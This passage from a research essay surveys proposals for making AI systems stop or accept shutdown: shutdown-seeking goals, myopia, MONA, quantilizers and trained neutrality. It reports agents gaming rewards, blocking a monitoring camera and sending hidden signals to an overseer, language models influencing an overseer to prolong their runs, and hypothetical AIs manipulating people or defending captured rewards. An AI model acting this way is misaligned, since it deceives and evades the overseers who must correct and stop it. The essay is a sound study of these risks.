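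This AI would try to set off its tripwire, whereas an ordinary tripwire has to catch an AI that may be trying to avoid it. The design also requires less of the people in charge than training an AI to accept shutdown on request, which works only if they recognise the danger in time and are willing to give up the AI's services. Conitzer doubts that we can count on either.

Conitzer sets out an informal theorem about when the valve would work. It describes each AI by a list of scores, one for every relevant ability. For any dangerous list of scores, there has to be a lower list for which four assumptions hold:

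1. Every AI with at least the lower scores is able to get past the inner barrier.
2. Before trying anything stronger, developers test an AI whose scores lie between the lower list and the dangerous one.
3. That AI immediately gets past the barrier and shuts itself down.
4. The developers then immediately stop building stronger AIs.

Under these assumptions, nobody ever builds a dangerous AI. Before building one, developers would test a weaker AI, which would shut itself down, and they would go no further.

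Suppose we score hacking ability from 0 to 10, an AI becomes dangerous at 8, and it can break through the barrier at 5. Developers build models that score 3, 4 and then 6. The third shuts itself down, and the developers stop building stronger ones. If the third model scores 9 instead, they get no warning before they have built a dangerous AI. They also get no warning if the barrier tests only hacking and the next model is dangerous because it is good at manipulating people.

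Conitzer regards the assumptions as strong and offers the theorem to show how much would have to go right. Three of the four assumptions depend on the developers, who must foresee every dangerous ability, advance in small steps and stop when an AI shuts itself down. Conitzer also considers the more modest claim that adding the valve to other safety measures would do no harm. This has no general proof either, because an AI that shut itself down might, by luck, have been good for people.

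### Harmful routes to shutdown

A goal of shutting down doesn't specify how the AI should do it. Conitzer's extreme example is an AI that shuts itself down by blowing up the world. An AI might also launch other powerful AIs to make sure it stays off, or spend months arranging the world so that its plan cannot fail. Conitzer would write "gracefully and quickly" into the goal, make the shutdown control by far the easiest way to shut down, and draw on research into AIs that change their surroundings as little as possible. These measures should work best for an AI that can easily pass the inner barrier, because one that can't will look for another way to shut down, and the people around it may be the easiest target.

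According to Goldstein and Robinson, Nate Soares and colleagues argued in 2015 that an AI that wants to be shut down will manipulate people into doing it. They preferred to design an AI that is indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. Threats are a particular concern because people may respond by switching the AI off, which is a risk for an AI with other goals but is what a shutdown-seeking AI wants. Doing real damage may also be more persuasive than threatening it.

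Goldstein and Robinson treat manipulation as a fault in the AI's surroundings that developers can correct, since each failure ends with the AI safely off. If an AI meant to make cute animal pictures produces disturbing ones so that someone will turn it off, its developers can arrange for the next version to gain less by misbehaving than by working. Goldstein and Robinson suggest a slow shutdown, which leaves the AI running but cuts its computing power until it can do almost nothing. Suppose that finishing the job leads to shutdown in ten days and a threat leads to it within the hour. If operators answered threats with a slow shutdown that took 30 days, the AI would be turned off sooner by finishing the job.

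This answer works well for disturbing pictures, but less well for an AI whose first act of manipulation could do irreversible harm, because developers would learn from it too late. A slow shutdown also requires operators to notice the manipulation and to control the AI's computing power. Operators who can do both can already shut the AI down from outside, whatever its goal.

The proposal also gives the AI a reason to acquire the abilities that its developers fear. Goldstein and Robinson reply that hacking and manipulation are useful for most goals, so other AIs would have about as much reason to acquire them, and that developers should make obedience the easiest path to shutdown. They also consider using the goal only while testing the development process, then giving the released AI a different goal. Users would no longer face an AI that wanted them to turn it off, but the released AI would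 have no tripwire.

### Copies and mislearned goals

A single AI model may run as thousands of copies at once, which makes it unclear what has to stop. If the AI counts only the copy doing the reasoning as itself, that copy can shut down while the rest carry on. If it counts every copy, Goldstein and Robinson note, it might try to destroy the world to make sure that none is left. Developers would have to teach it a definition of itself between these two, and it would have to apply that definition to altered versions of itself too.

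The AI might also build helpers to reach its goal sooner. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to make them shutdown-seeking too, because it would worry about their goals for the same reasons that people worry about its own. Salib's argument that AIs will fear their successors has a similar basis, but it fits this case poorly because an AI that expects to be off soon has little reason to care what its helpers do afterwards. Helpers that want to shut down will also tend to disappear, leaving behind any that do not.

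Training may not produce the intended goal, as happened with the agent that came to pursue keys for their own sake. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an AI rewarded for pressing a shutdown button might come to value the pressing itself, and so disconnect the button and press it forever. If it instead came to value shutting down as many times as possible, it would need someone to keep restarting it.

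Goldstein and Robinson suggest that negative rewards, as in the AIXI model, might build the goal in more deeply. But the AIXI result concerns an agent that maximises reward by definition, and a trained model may learn to pursue something else. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that their proposal does little about an AI that imitates a safe one until it is released, or one whose goals change later. Conitzer adds that a written instruction is only one influence on a language model. If training has also taught the model to complete every objective, it may put off shutting down until it has finished the secondary objective, and may make major changes in the world along the way.

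Rewarding progress towards shutdown could be another mistake. Developers often reward useful steps as well as the final result, because an AI learns faster when it is rewarded more often. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) studied a simple world with a starting state, a slightly unpleasant intermediate step, and a valuable goal beyond it. They prove that even a slight reward for the step, given because it leads to the goal, can produce the worst possible behaviour, in which the agent stays at the step for ever. This happens when the goal is very valuable but the agent can reach it only rarely, while it can stay at the step indefinitely.

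An AI can shut down permanently only once, so the same error could undo a shutdown goal. Suppose that shutting down earns 20 points and each minute spent at the shutdown button earns 1. The 20 points are available at any time, so a patient AI gains by waiting and may never press the button. Developers could reward only the shutdown itself, which would slow training, or subtract points for every minute of operation, as on the scale from −1 to 0.

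The error would be harder to avoid if the AI learned its rewards from human judgements. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning rewards from people's choices can confuse means with ends, because people often choose a step for what it leads to.

### What developers do after a stop

An AI that shuts itself down earns its developer nothing. Goldstein and Robinson think the developer can find out how the AI got past the barrier and then try again. Conitzer fears that repeating this cycle could make the valve useless. In the hacking example, a developer whose model gets past a barrier set at 5 might raise the barrier to 7 and then to 9. An AI becomes dangerous at 8, so it could then be dangerous before it was able to get past the barrier and shut itself down.

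Conitzer accepts that a restart could be reasonable if careful study of the stop gave good grounds for confidence. But developers might also compete over who will take the larger risk, and a dangerous ability that nobody anticipated would probably emerge eventually. This second outcome seems more realistic for companies already racing to automate AI research.

Developers can partly control sudden jumps in ability by testing more versions between one model and the next. A jump would not always be disastrous, because a very able AI with the right goal would still prefer the easiest way to shut down. However, the AI would have many other ways to shut down, and its developers would not have seen a weaker version take the safe one.

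A barrier that works well for years creates a different risk. Conitzer imagines a very powerful AI that keeps failing to shut itself down and helps so much that people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, until one day it succeeds. People could go back to a slightly weaker model if a new ability let the AI succeed, but if the cause was a widely publicised discovery, the weaker model might be able to use it too. Conitzer recommends barriers that an AI gets past either at once or never, so that any stop comes before people rely on the system.

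The AI might also waste its users' money by spending all its time on the barrier. Conitzer thinks this could easily happen if someone carelessly gave today's language models such a goal. But developers should be able to set things up so that an AI does better by soon giving up and turning to its work, and they would have a strong commercial incentive to do so.

### Would an AI that could set its own reward lose interest in acting?

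Something similar might happen without any special design. If an AI works only for reward and becomes able to set the reward itself, it no longer needs to work. Researchers call this reward capture, reward hacking or wireheading. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach turned the idea into a joke, the "Lebowski theorem", which holds that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function". The name refers to the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. Handelman (2018) reposted the joke in April 2018 in *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’*.

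The blog post that Handelman shared, *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, presents Bach's tweet as a tongue-in-cheek reply to Nick Bostrom's fear of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The essay *The Lebowski Theorem* argues more seriously that an AI sophisticated enough to kill everyone for paperclips would find it easier to bribe somebody to change its code, or to copy itself with a reward that is easier to earn. If Bach is right, this is negative feedback on action, because a more able AI is more likely to capture its reward and then stop doing anything else.

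In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had already reached a different conclusion. They imagined a "delusion box", which stands for any means by which an agent can alter its own observations, including its reward. An agent that wants reward will use the box to set it permanently to the maximum of 1. Let P be the agent's confidence that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects from working honestly. Each step with the box is worth at least P, and each step without it at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

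P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that earns 0.5 by honest work will switch once it is 67% sure of the box, and one that earns 0.9 will switch once it is 91% sure. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) cautions that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs.

So far, Ring and Orseau's agent behaves much as Bach predicts. They then suppose that something in the world can rewrite the agent's code, turning it into a simple program that no longer sets the reward to 1. The agent now receives full reward only while its code survives, so it behaves like an agent whose only purpose is survival. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box to drug use but point out that, unlike a human addict, the agent can still reason. It can also still perceive its surroundings, because it has replaced only the reward signal.

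*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent has reason to interfere with its reward even if its designers meant the reward only as a message. If people send a reward whenever they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfies them, and nothing it observes can prove otherwise. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that receives reward when its camera detects a smile, and glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens. It might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph. It could also keep using more energy to protect the camera from ever less likely threats, such as a comet, until too little was left for people to grow food.

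Cohen explains in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that this conclusion depends on six assumptions and concerns an agent that plans over the long term.

Bach's argument fails for agents that plan for the long term. Bach correctly predicts that an agent will choose the easier of two ways to get reward, but once the agent has captured its reward, it can get more only by protecting it. Suppose the agent then gets a reward of 1 per step, with a 1% chance at each step that someone switches it off. It can expect about 100 steps of reward, or about 200 if it halves the risk. An agent that cares only about the current step gets 1 whatever it does, so it has no reason to reduce the risk. A patient agent would stop doing useful work and also become harder to switch off.

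Martin and colleagues' result suggests a way to change this. If rewards range from −1 to 0, a captured reward is worth at most 0, which is also the value of death. The agent would gain nothing by defending its reward, and if it saw any chance of losing control of the reward later, it would do better to shut down. This conclusion comes from combining the two models, and it holds only for an agent that actually maximises reward.

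A trained model may not be such an agent. Someone who enjoys a video game may not want to cheat for a high score, even though the score taught them how to play. A model that has learned to care about its task could likewise leave its reward alone, and then it would neither retire as Bach predicts nor build a fortress. Developers also have good reason to train models not to tamper with their rewards, because a model that does is useless as well as dangerous. If they succeed, they remove any braking effect reward capture might have had.

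### How the proposals do on the five tests

A shutdown goal does well on the test of origin because the AI gets past the barrier through its own growing ability, which no monitor has to measure. But the response is less gradual than a reactor's. Nuclear fuel captures more neutrons with each degree of warming, whereas an AI slightly too weak to pass the barrier may work as steadily as a much weaker one. Reward capture arises without a barrier, but it fails the test of strength for a patient agent, which also uses the ability that captures the reward to defend it.

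A shutdown goal could act fast enough if the AI can get past the barrier without long preparation. Whether the goal would be strong enough depends on training. It would have to outweigh everything the AI had learned about finishing its work, and developers mostly reward finishing work.

The AI itself might protect the mechanism. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to resist losing its shutdown goal, because without the goal it would be less likely to shut down. The mechanism is more vulnerable to its developers, who can strengthen the barrier or leave the goal out of the next model. Although the AI need not recognise its own danger, developers have to judge in advance which abilities are dangerous. If they overlooked one, they would repeat the mistake engineers made about the RBMK's control rods in 1983.

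### Has a trained system shown the effect?

No published experiment appears to have trained an AI to seek shutdown and then found that more capable versions stop more readily. Goldstein and Robinson make a philosophical case, and Conitzer makes a theoretical one. Biyani and colleagues cite the shutdown-seeking proposal, but the seven models they interrupted were general-purpose commercial ones.

The most relevant results from trained systems mostly suggest that agents learn to keep going rather than stop. Conitzer cites an experiment in which Yuri Burda and colleagues trained game-playing agents to seek out whatever was new to them. The agents learned to avoid dying without being rewarded for survival. Death only sent them back to the start of the game, but the start had become too familiar. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) concludes that an agent needs a goal, a threat to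 that goal and enough opportunity to act in order to protect itself, but doesn't need to be superintelligent.

Researchers could test a shutdown goal by training models of several sizes to prefer shutdown to finishing a task. Each model would have to solve the same harmless puzzle to reach its shutdown control, and the researchers would check whether larger models stop more often and without side effects. They would have to vary the environment widely between training and testing, because a model rewarded for pressing a button in one simple environment may learn to press it only there.

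## Do short horizons and modest goals remove the drive to continue?

A milder approach than making an AI seek shutdown is to remove its reasons to continue. Developers could make the agent care only about the near future, want only a limited amount of something, or have no preference about how long it runs. If these designs worked, they would remove much of the motive to resist shutdown. But an agent with no reason to resist being stopped may also have no reason to stop, so most of these designs aim for zero feedback rather than negative feedback.

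### The discount factor

Theorists measure an agent's patience with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies the value of a reward one step away by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. With a γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts as about 0.35. A myopic agent has a low γ, and a fully myopic one has a γ of 0, so it values only the current step's reward.

Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step, and somebody is going to shut it down after the current one. If it prevents this and runs indefinitely, it gains all the later rewards, which it values at

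γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ / (1 − γ)

If the agent must give up 1 unit of reward to prevent the shutdown, it resists only when γ is above 0.5. A more capable agent might find a way to give up only 0.1, and would then resist whenever γ is above about 0.09. If the agent must give up c, the threshold is c / (1 + c).

An agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0.3 values its future reward at 0.43. It accepts shutdown when resisting would lose it 1 unit of reward, but resists when the loss falls to 0.1, even though γ is the same. Partial myopia therefore restrains agents less as they become more capable, which makes the feedback positive. Greater capability probably also raises the reward the agent earns at each step, which further lowers the γ above which it resists.

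Full myopia doesn't erode in this way. With a γ of 0, the agent places no value on future reward, however capable it is, so it gains nothing by staying on after the current step and the sign is zero. The agent won't help anyone shut it down, though, and if stopping immediately would forfeit the current step's reward, it has a reason to finish that step first.

Discounting can make an agent finish sooner when the reward comes only at the end of a task. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training language models with a reward for correct answers that shrinks as the reasoning gets longer. If each token multiplied the reward by 0.999, an answer after 500 tokens would earn 0.61 of the full reward, and one after 1,000 tokens would earn 0.37. The discount shortened the models' reasoning. A more capable model can presumably reach the answer in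 fewer tokens and so stop earlier, which is a mild kind of negative feedback. But the model stops because it has finished, and being interrupted just before the answer would lose it more expected reward than being interrupted at the start.

### An agent in a sealed room

A designer can make an agent ignore all reward after a fixed point, rather than discount future reward gradually. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that tries to maximise its reward only until the end of the current episode, a work session with a time limit. The agent is a mathematical ideal, like AIXI, on which it is based.

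Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe an agent whose computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed. If someone presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent receives zero reward for every remaining step. By the time its output can affect the outside world, the agent has already received all the reward it is trying to maximize, so power in the outside world is useless to it. They argue that it would keep doing its task even if it knew everything, including how to take over.

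They also prove that the agent would be useful. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions, and the agent learns from what happens. It asks for the mentor less and less often, and in the long run earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

The argument depends on what the agent believes, and Cohen and colleagues found a case where it can fail. Their agent might suspect that its reward is whatever number is stored in the computer's memory. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that would later change that number. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, the agent cannot rule out this theory of its reward, because it predicts the same observations as the intended one.

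Their remedy is to make the agent favour theories that need little memory to simulate an episode. A theory in which outside events affect the current reward must track the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory than tracking one room. With a strong enough penalty on memory, the agent will probably settle on harmless theories eventually. The proof assumes that harmful theories need more memory. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues point out that among the better agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. This is suggestive, but far from a test of the assumption. The agent could also hold a harmful theory for a period before it settles on a harmless one.

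Inside the room, the agent does have a reason to continue, because it loses up to 50 units of reward if the operator leaves with 50 steps to go. A more capable agent would be better at persuading the operator to stay, so until the time limit, the feedback is positive on the narrow question of whether the episode continues. The time limit works like an outside trip on a reactor, since it ends the episode however capable the agent is.

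### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied a similar idea to real language models at Google DeepMind. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, a term they used broadly to mean earning a high reward through behaviour the designers would not want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, because people find these hardest to detect. An early step may even undermine the checks on later ones.

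Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", strengthens an action only for the reward it receives at that step, which amounts to setting γ to 0. To keep the agent useful on long tasks, an overseer adds a second reward for how helpful the action seems likely to be later. The agent thus chooses the action that maximises

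immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The overseer has to predict how useful the action will be without seeing the result. The agent can learn a long plan only if each step looks sensible to the overseer, and it gains nothing from setting up a trick that succeeds later. But the agent still has an incentive to make the current step look better than it is.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program could pass. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of good tests.

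In the second setting, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to signal the nationality through the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher with almost no money left after expenses, it described the debt burden as very low. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the same finances left "very little disposable income". The MONA model didn't do this, and scored about as well as a model can without knowing the nationality.

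The third setting is the most relevant to shutdown. It was a gridworld, a simple game on a grid of squares, and the agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the game when it detected a box going in. There were two boxes, so an agent could block the camera with one, keep the game going and score twice. The camera is effectively an outside trip, and blocking it is a small act of shutdown resistance. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, and the MONA agent did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast, with hacking rates of 91.5% under ordinary reinforcement learning and 0% under MONA.

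These results depend on a good overseer. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The agent soon learned to send hidden signals to the copy. In the camera game, the overseer's approval came from a ready-made description of good play. When *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* replaced this with an overseer that had to learn what to approve, agents behaved as intended 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the ready-made description.

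MONA also limits what an agent can achieve. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that experts took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise against using MONA for current systems, whose mistakes people can still mostly detect and correct. They intend it for later systems that are too capable for people to catch and correct their mistakes this way.

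MONA removes a training incentive to avoid being stopped, but does not add one to stop. Keeping that incentive at zero also takes continued work. MONA does nothing about hacks that fit inside one step, so developers have to choose steps too short for the agent to do serious harm in any one of them, and shorten them as agents become able to do more in each step. A developer that kept the same step length from one model to the next would lose protection in much the same way as an agent with a γ of 0.3.

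### How longer aims can return

An agent trained with a one-step horizon may still plan further ahead. Developers train language models to predict the next token, but the models write coherent paragraphs, which requires some preparation for later sentences. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning provides. If developers also give a model a stable character, with values that extend beyond the current step, it may pursue long plans that its rewards never encouraged.

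Deployment can have the same effect. An operator can run a short-sighted model inside a program that saves the model's notes, passes them to the next step and instructs the model to pursue a goal for a month. The model may then work toward that goal at each step because it is following instructions, even if it gives no weight to future rewards.

Companies also want agents that plan ahead. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes training agents to run simulated businesses for 90 days. The researchers took a recorded run, restored the business to its state on a morning between day 60 and day 85, and had the agent continue from there four times. A continuation earned a reward of 1 if it was valid and made more profit by the end than the recorded run, so a decision on day 60 could affect a reward 30 days later. In one example, where a supplier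 had just failed to deliver, the continuations that beat the recorded run made $721 more on average than the others, partly through higher sales and less spoiled stock.

MONA excludes this kind of reward because it depends on actual outcomes over a long period. Nothing suggests that these agents resisted shutdown. But a business that closes on day 61 makes no profit on day 89, so the training rewards the kind of foresight that gives an agent a reason to keep running. Myopia therefore does poorly on the test of removal, since developers can lengthen the horizon and have good commercial reasons to do so.

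### Quantilizers

A goal can also be modest in how hard it makes an agent try. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random from fairly good actions instead of always taking the best. It starts from a base behaviour, such as what human workers would do. It ranks the possible actions by how useful they seem, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them in proportion to how often the base behaviour would choose it.

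This limits the harm the agent can do. Let p(a) be the probability that the base behaviour chooses action a. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q, and the quantilizer has to scale this up to 1, so it chooses each of them with probability p(a)/q. It never chooses the rest. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If C(a) is the cost of an action, and is never negative, then

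expected cost ≤ Σ (p(a) / q) × C(a) = (1/q) × expected cost of the base behaviour

With a q of 0.01, the quantilizer takes a random action from the best 1%, and its expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base behaviour. If human workers would disable an off switch in one task in a million, the quantilizer would do so in at most one in 10,000.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The apple is very likely to be safe, even though nobody has checked it. But it is hard to know how many apples in a heap are rotten. Developers would have to estimate the expected harm from the base behaviour, including rare disasters that may never have happened, and decide how much risk to accept.

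The bound holds however good the agent is at ranking actions, a guarantee that partial myopia doesn't provide. But greater ability can still increase the risk up to that bound. A weak quantilizer may fail to predict that disabling the off switch would help, rank that action low, and never take it. A stronger one predicts this, ranks the action in the top 1%, and becomes up to 100 times as likely to take it as a person would be. The feedback is then positive up to the bound. The bound also rises on long tasks if the agent quantilizes each decision separately. A disaster that takes two decisions can become 10,000 times as likely, and one that takes three a million times as likely.

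Choosing less than the best option therefore protects people only when the base behaviour is already safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) applies its power-seeking theorems to quantilizers whose base behaviour gives every outcome the same probability. In the earlier example with 99 rooms and one shutdown state, such a quantilizer would end up in shutdown only 1% of the time, averaged over all the ways of assigning rewards, which is no better than an agent that always takes the best option.

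### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any outcome that is good enough. If its goal is to write 100 reports, it gains nothing by writing another. A weak satisficer might need 100 hours to write them and a strong one only an hour, so the stronger agent needs to stay on for less time. If the agent also received a small penalty for every step it ran, it would stop once it had finished, and a more capable agent would stop sooner.

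A modest goal is one of the more natural ways to get negative feedback, but it fails if the agent keeps working to become surer of its success, as Goldstein and Robinson's paperclip maker does. The penalty for running would have to outweigh every such gain, and a capable agent may find many of them. A satisficer also has a reason to resist if someone tries to stop it after 60 reports, before it has reached its goal.

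Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has raised a different objection, that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser. A satisficer's goal sets how much is enough but doesn't restrict how the agent gets there, so the agent accepts any plan that meets its standard. Building or becoming an agent that produces as many reports as possible would meet a standard of 100. The satisficer could adopt this plan without preferring it, simply because it came across the plan before a harmless one. A more capable agent can think of more such plans and carry them out.

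### Impact penalties

Some designers try to restrict the side effects directly. Alexander Turner and colleagues developed attainable utility preservation, a method in which the agent loses reward for changing how well it could achieve a set of other goals. Each action is compared with doing nothing. Gains in this ability count as much as losses, so the agent loses reward for acquiring power as well as for breaking things.

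Suppose the agent will be off if it does nothing, and could then score 0 on the other goals. If it disables its off switch, it could score 10. At 0.5 per unit of change, the penalty for disabling the switch is 5, so the agent accepts shutdown if it would gain only 4 by staying on. A more capable agent might gain 8 by staying on, but if it could also score 20 on the other goals, the penalty would be 10 and it would still accept shutdown.

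In this example, the penalty exceeds the reward by 1 for the weaker agent and by 2 for the stronger one. Greater ability makes the agent less willing to resist, so the feedback is negative. Thorstad's defence of obedient agents depends on a penalty that grows with what the agent could gain by continuing, and this method can provide one.

However, if the stronger agent could earn 12 by staying on, it would accept the penalty of 10 and disable the switch. To keep the feedback negative, developers have to choose other goals on which the agent's ability rises at least as fast as its reward from the task. The agent might also avoid the penalty by building a helper, if the comparison covers only what the agent itself could do. Turner and colleagues have tested the method in gridworlds and in a game based on Conway's Game of Life, where suitable goals are easier to choose than in an office or a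 data centre. Even if the penalty works, it only discourages an agent from interfering with a shutdown that somebody else has started, and doesn't make the agent end its own work when nobody is stopping it.

### Goals with a set point

A thermostat's goal has a set point, since it keeps a room at a certain temperature instead of making it as hot as possible. An AI agent's goal could also have a set point, such as keeping a warehouse's stock near 500 boxes. The agent would lose reward for having too few or too many, so it would gain nothing by stocking a million.

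A goal such as keeping 500 boxes in stock resembles a reactor's feedback, since any departure from the target prompts a correction. But the correction acts on the number of boxes, not the agent's own activity. The agent has to keep running to maintain the stock, so if it expects the stock to run down without it, it has a reason to resist shutdown, and a more capable agent has more ways to resist. The goal does limit how much the agent can gain, because no outcome is better than having 500 boxes at every step.

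Language models may also fail to keep to a goal of this kind. In 2025 Roland Pihlakas and colleagues gave models long simulated tasks that required them to hold one or more quantities near a target, or to harvest a resource without exhausting it. The models often did well at first, but in some runs they began to ignore the targets and push a quantity as high as possible, or to pursue one objective and neglect the rest, and they usually did not recover. The researchers argue that the mistakes resembled a maximiser's too consistently to be ordinary confusion.

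The models are now at least a year old, and more capable ones may do better. Still, the failure appeared only after a period of success, so a short test would have missed the drift and shown only that the models understood the goal. This matters for an agent that is supposed to run for weeks.

### No preference about when to stop

Thornley's theorems about the shutdown button imply that an agent with complete preferences will seldom be neutral about shutdown. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. A trajectory is everything an agent observes and does from start to shutdown. The agent should prefer some trajectories to others of the same length, such as those that make more money for its user, but have no preference between trajectories of different lengths.

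Here an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Thornley gives the example of someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream. Adding chocolate chips improves the mint, but the person may still choose at random between that and pistachio. If the two flavours had been exactly equal in value, the person would always have chosen the mint with chips. The proposed agent never prefers a long trajectory to a short one, however much the long one is improved.

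Choosing at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it would be dangerous. But in practice an agent can rarely decide how long it runs, and can only change the odds of a longer or shorter run. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will never give anything up to change those odds. For example, in one test question that researchers later gave to language models, the task is to draft a speech for a mayor, and the agent can put some effort into making a longer run more likely.

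| | Chance of a short run | Score if the run is short | Chance of a long run | Score if the run is long | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the odds alone | 60% | 4 | 40% | 9 | 6.0 |
| Change the odds | 30% | 3 | 70% | 8 | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its expected score changes the odds of a short or long run. A neutral agent only compares runs of the same length. Changing the odds makes its speech worse in both short and long runs, so it doesn't change them.

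In the inequality for Thornley's first theorem, a more capable agent resists because it can change the odds of shutdown by more. A neutral agent ignores that gain however large it is, so the feedback from this effect is zero. But if resisting took no resources, the neutral agent would have no reason to leave its shutdown alone and might interfere by chance. Greater ability brings the resources needed closer to zero, although resisting will nearly always take at least a little time or computation.

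Thornley presents the proposal as a third line of defence, for cases where developers have failed both to give an agent the right goals and to make it averse to resisting shutdown. Training for it should be easier because it doesn't depend on complicated human wishes. Anyone can measure how long a run lasted, while deciding whether an action counts as resistance can require judgement.

### Training agents to be neutral

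*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) first tested the method on very simple gridworld agents. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to neural networks and language models. In the gridworlds, an agent collects coins until the game shuts it down, and can press a button to delay the shutdown.

The agent plays the same world 32 times in a row, without being able to remember its earlier choices. Its reward shrinks if it keeps choosing the same length. For collecting coins worth C in round i, it receives

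λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × C / M

Here M is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, n is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose that length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant below 1. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.8, and the agent has chosen the long run in each of the first three rounds. In the fourth round, the best possible long run earns 0.8^1.5, or about 0.72, and the best possible short run earns 0.8^−1.5, or about 1.40. Because the agent can't remember which lengths it has chosen, its best strategy is to choose at random each time.

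Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality on a scale from 0, for an agent that always chooses the same length, to 1, for an even split. A split of 79 to 21 scores about 0.74. They measured usefulness as the share of the coins available at its chosen length that the agent collected. In new gridworlds, ordinary agents scored 0 for neutrality and between 0.64 and 0.67 for usefulness, depending on the training algorithm. Agents trained with the new reward scored about 0.75 to 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. The rise in usefulness surprised the researchers, who suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training worlds too closely.

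They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, on written descriptions of such choices. On 1,000 new questions, a model with ordinary training chose the long run every time, and the neutral model chose it 436 times. Both models always took the more valuable coin for the length they had chosen.

In a harder test, Cullen and colleagues checked whether this carried over to shutdown resistance, which the training had not covered. The models could influence a human overseer so that they ran for longer, but doing so would worsen their performance at any given run length. The ordinary model chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time and the neutral model 47%. That is a large reduction, but a truly neutral agent would never have done it. A 47% rate is about what we would expect from a model that had only learned to pick at random whenever a question mentioned run length.

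A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* addresses this with larger models and 500 questions like the one about the mayor's speech.

| Model | Average probability of changing the odds, before and after training | Questions on which this was the likeliest answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62%, then 30% | 59%, then 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42%, then 23% | 53%, then 0% |

Both models moved well below 50%, as the theory predicts, whereas random choice would have brought them towards it. In further tests, the Qwen model was close to indifferent when changing the odds did not lower its score, and chose to change them when doing so improved its score at every length. The Llama model was reluctant even then, so it seems to have learned a cruder rule against influencing shutdown. This may not be bad for safety, but it isn't the preference the training was meant to produce.

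The remaining probabilities are high for a safety measure. A model that samples its answers from these probabilities would still give something up to prolong its run in about a quarter of cases. The tests also used multiple-choice questions rather than working agents with access to a real off switch. Both models in the later version have about eight billion parameters, so the results don't show whether neutrality gets stronger or weaker with size.

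### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up too much performance. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more, enough to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, but a neutral agent presses it only about half the time. If the longer run offered 100 coins and the shorter run offered one, the neutral agent would collect about 50 on average. The loss grows without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable.

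Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness does not capture this loss, because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Both agents in Thorstad's example would get a perfect score. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay their taxes, reasoning that they will be better off not paying whether or not they go to jail. This person ignores how paying affects their chance of going to jail, just as the neutral agent ignores how the button affects the length of its run.

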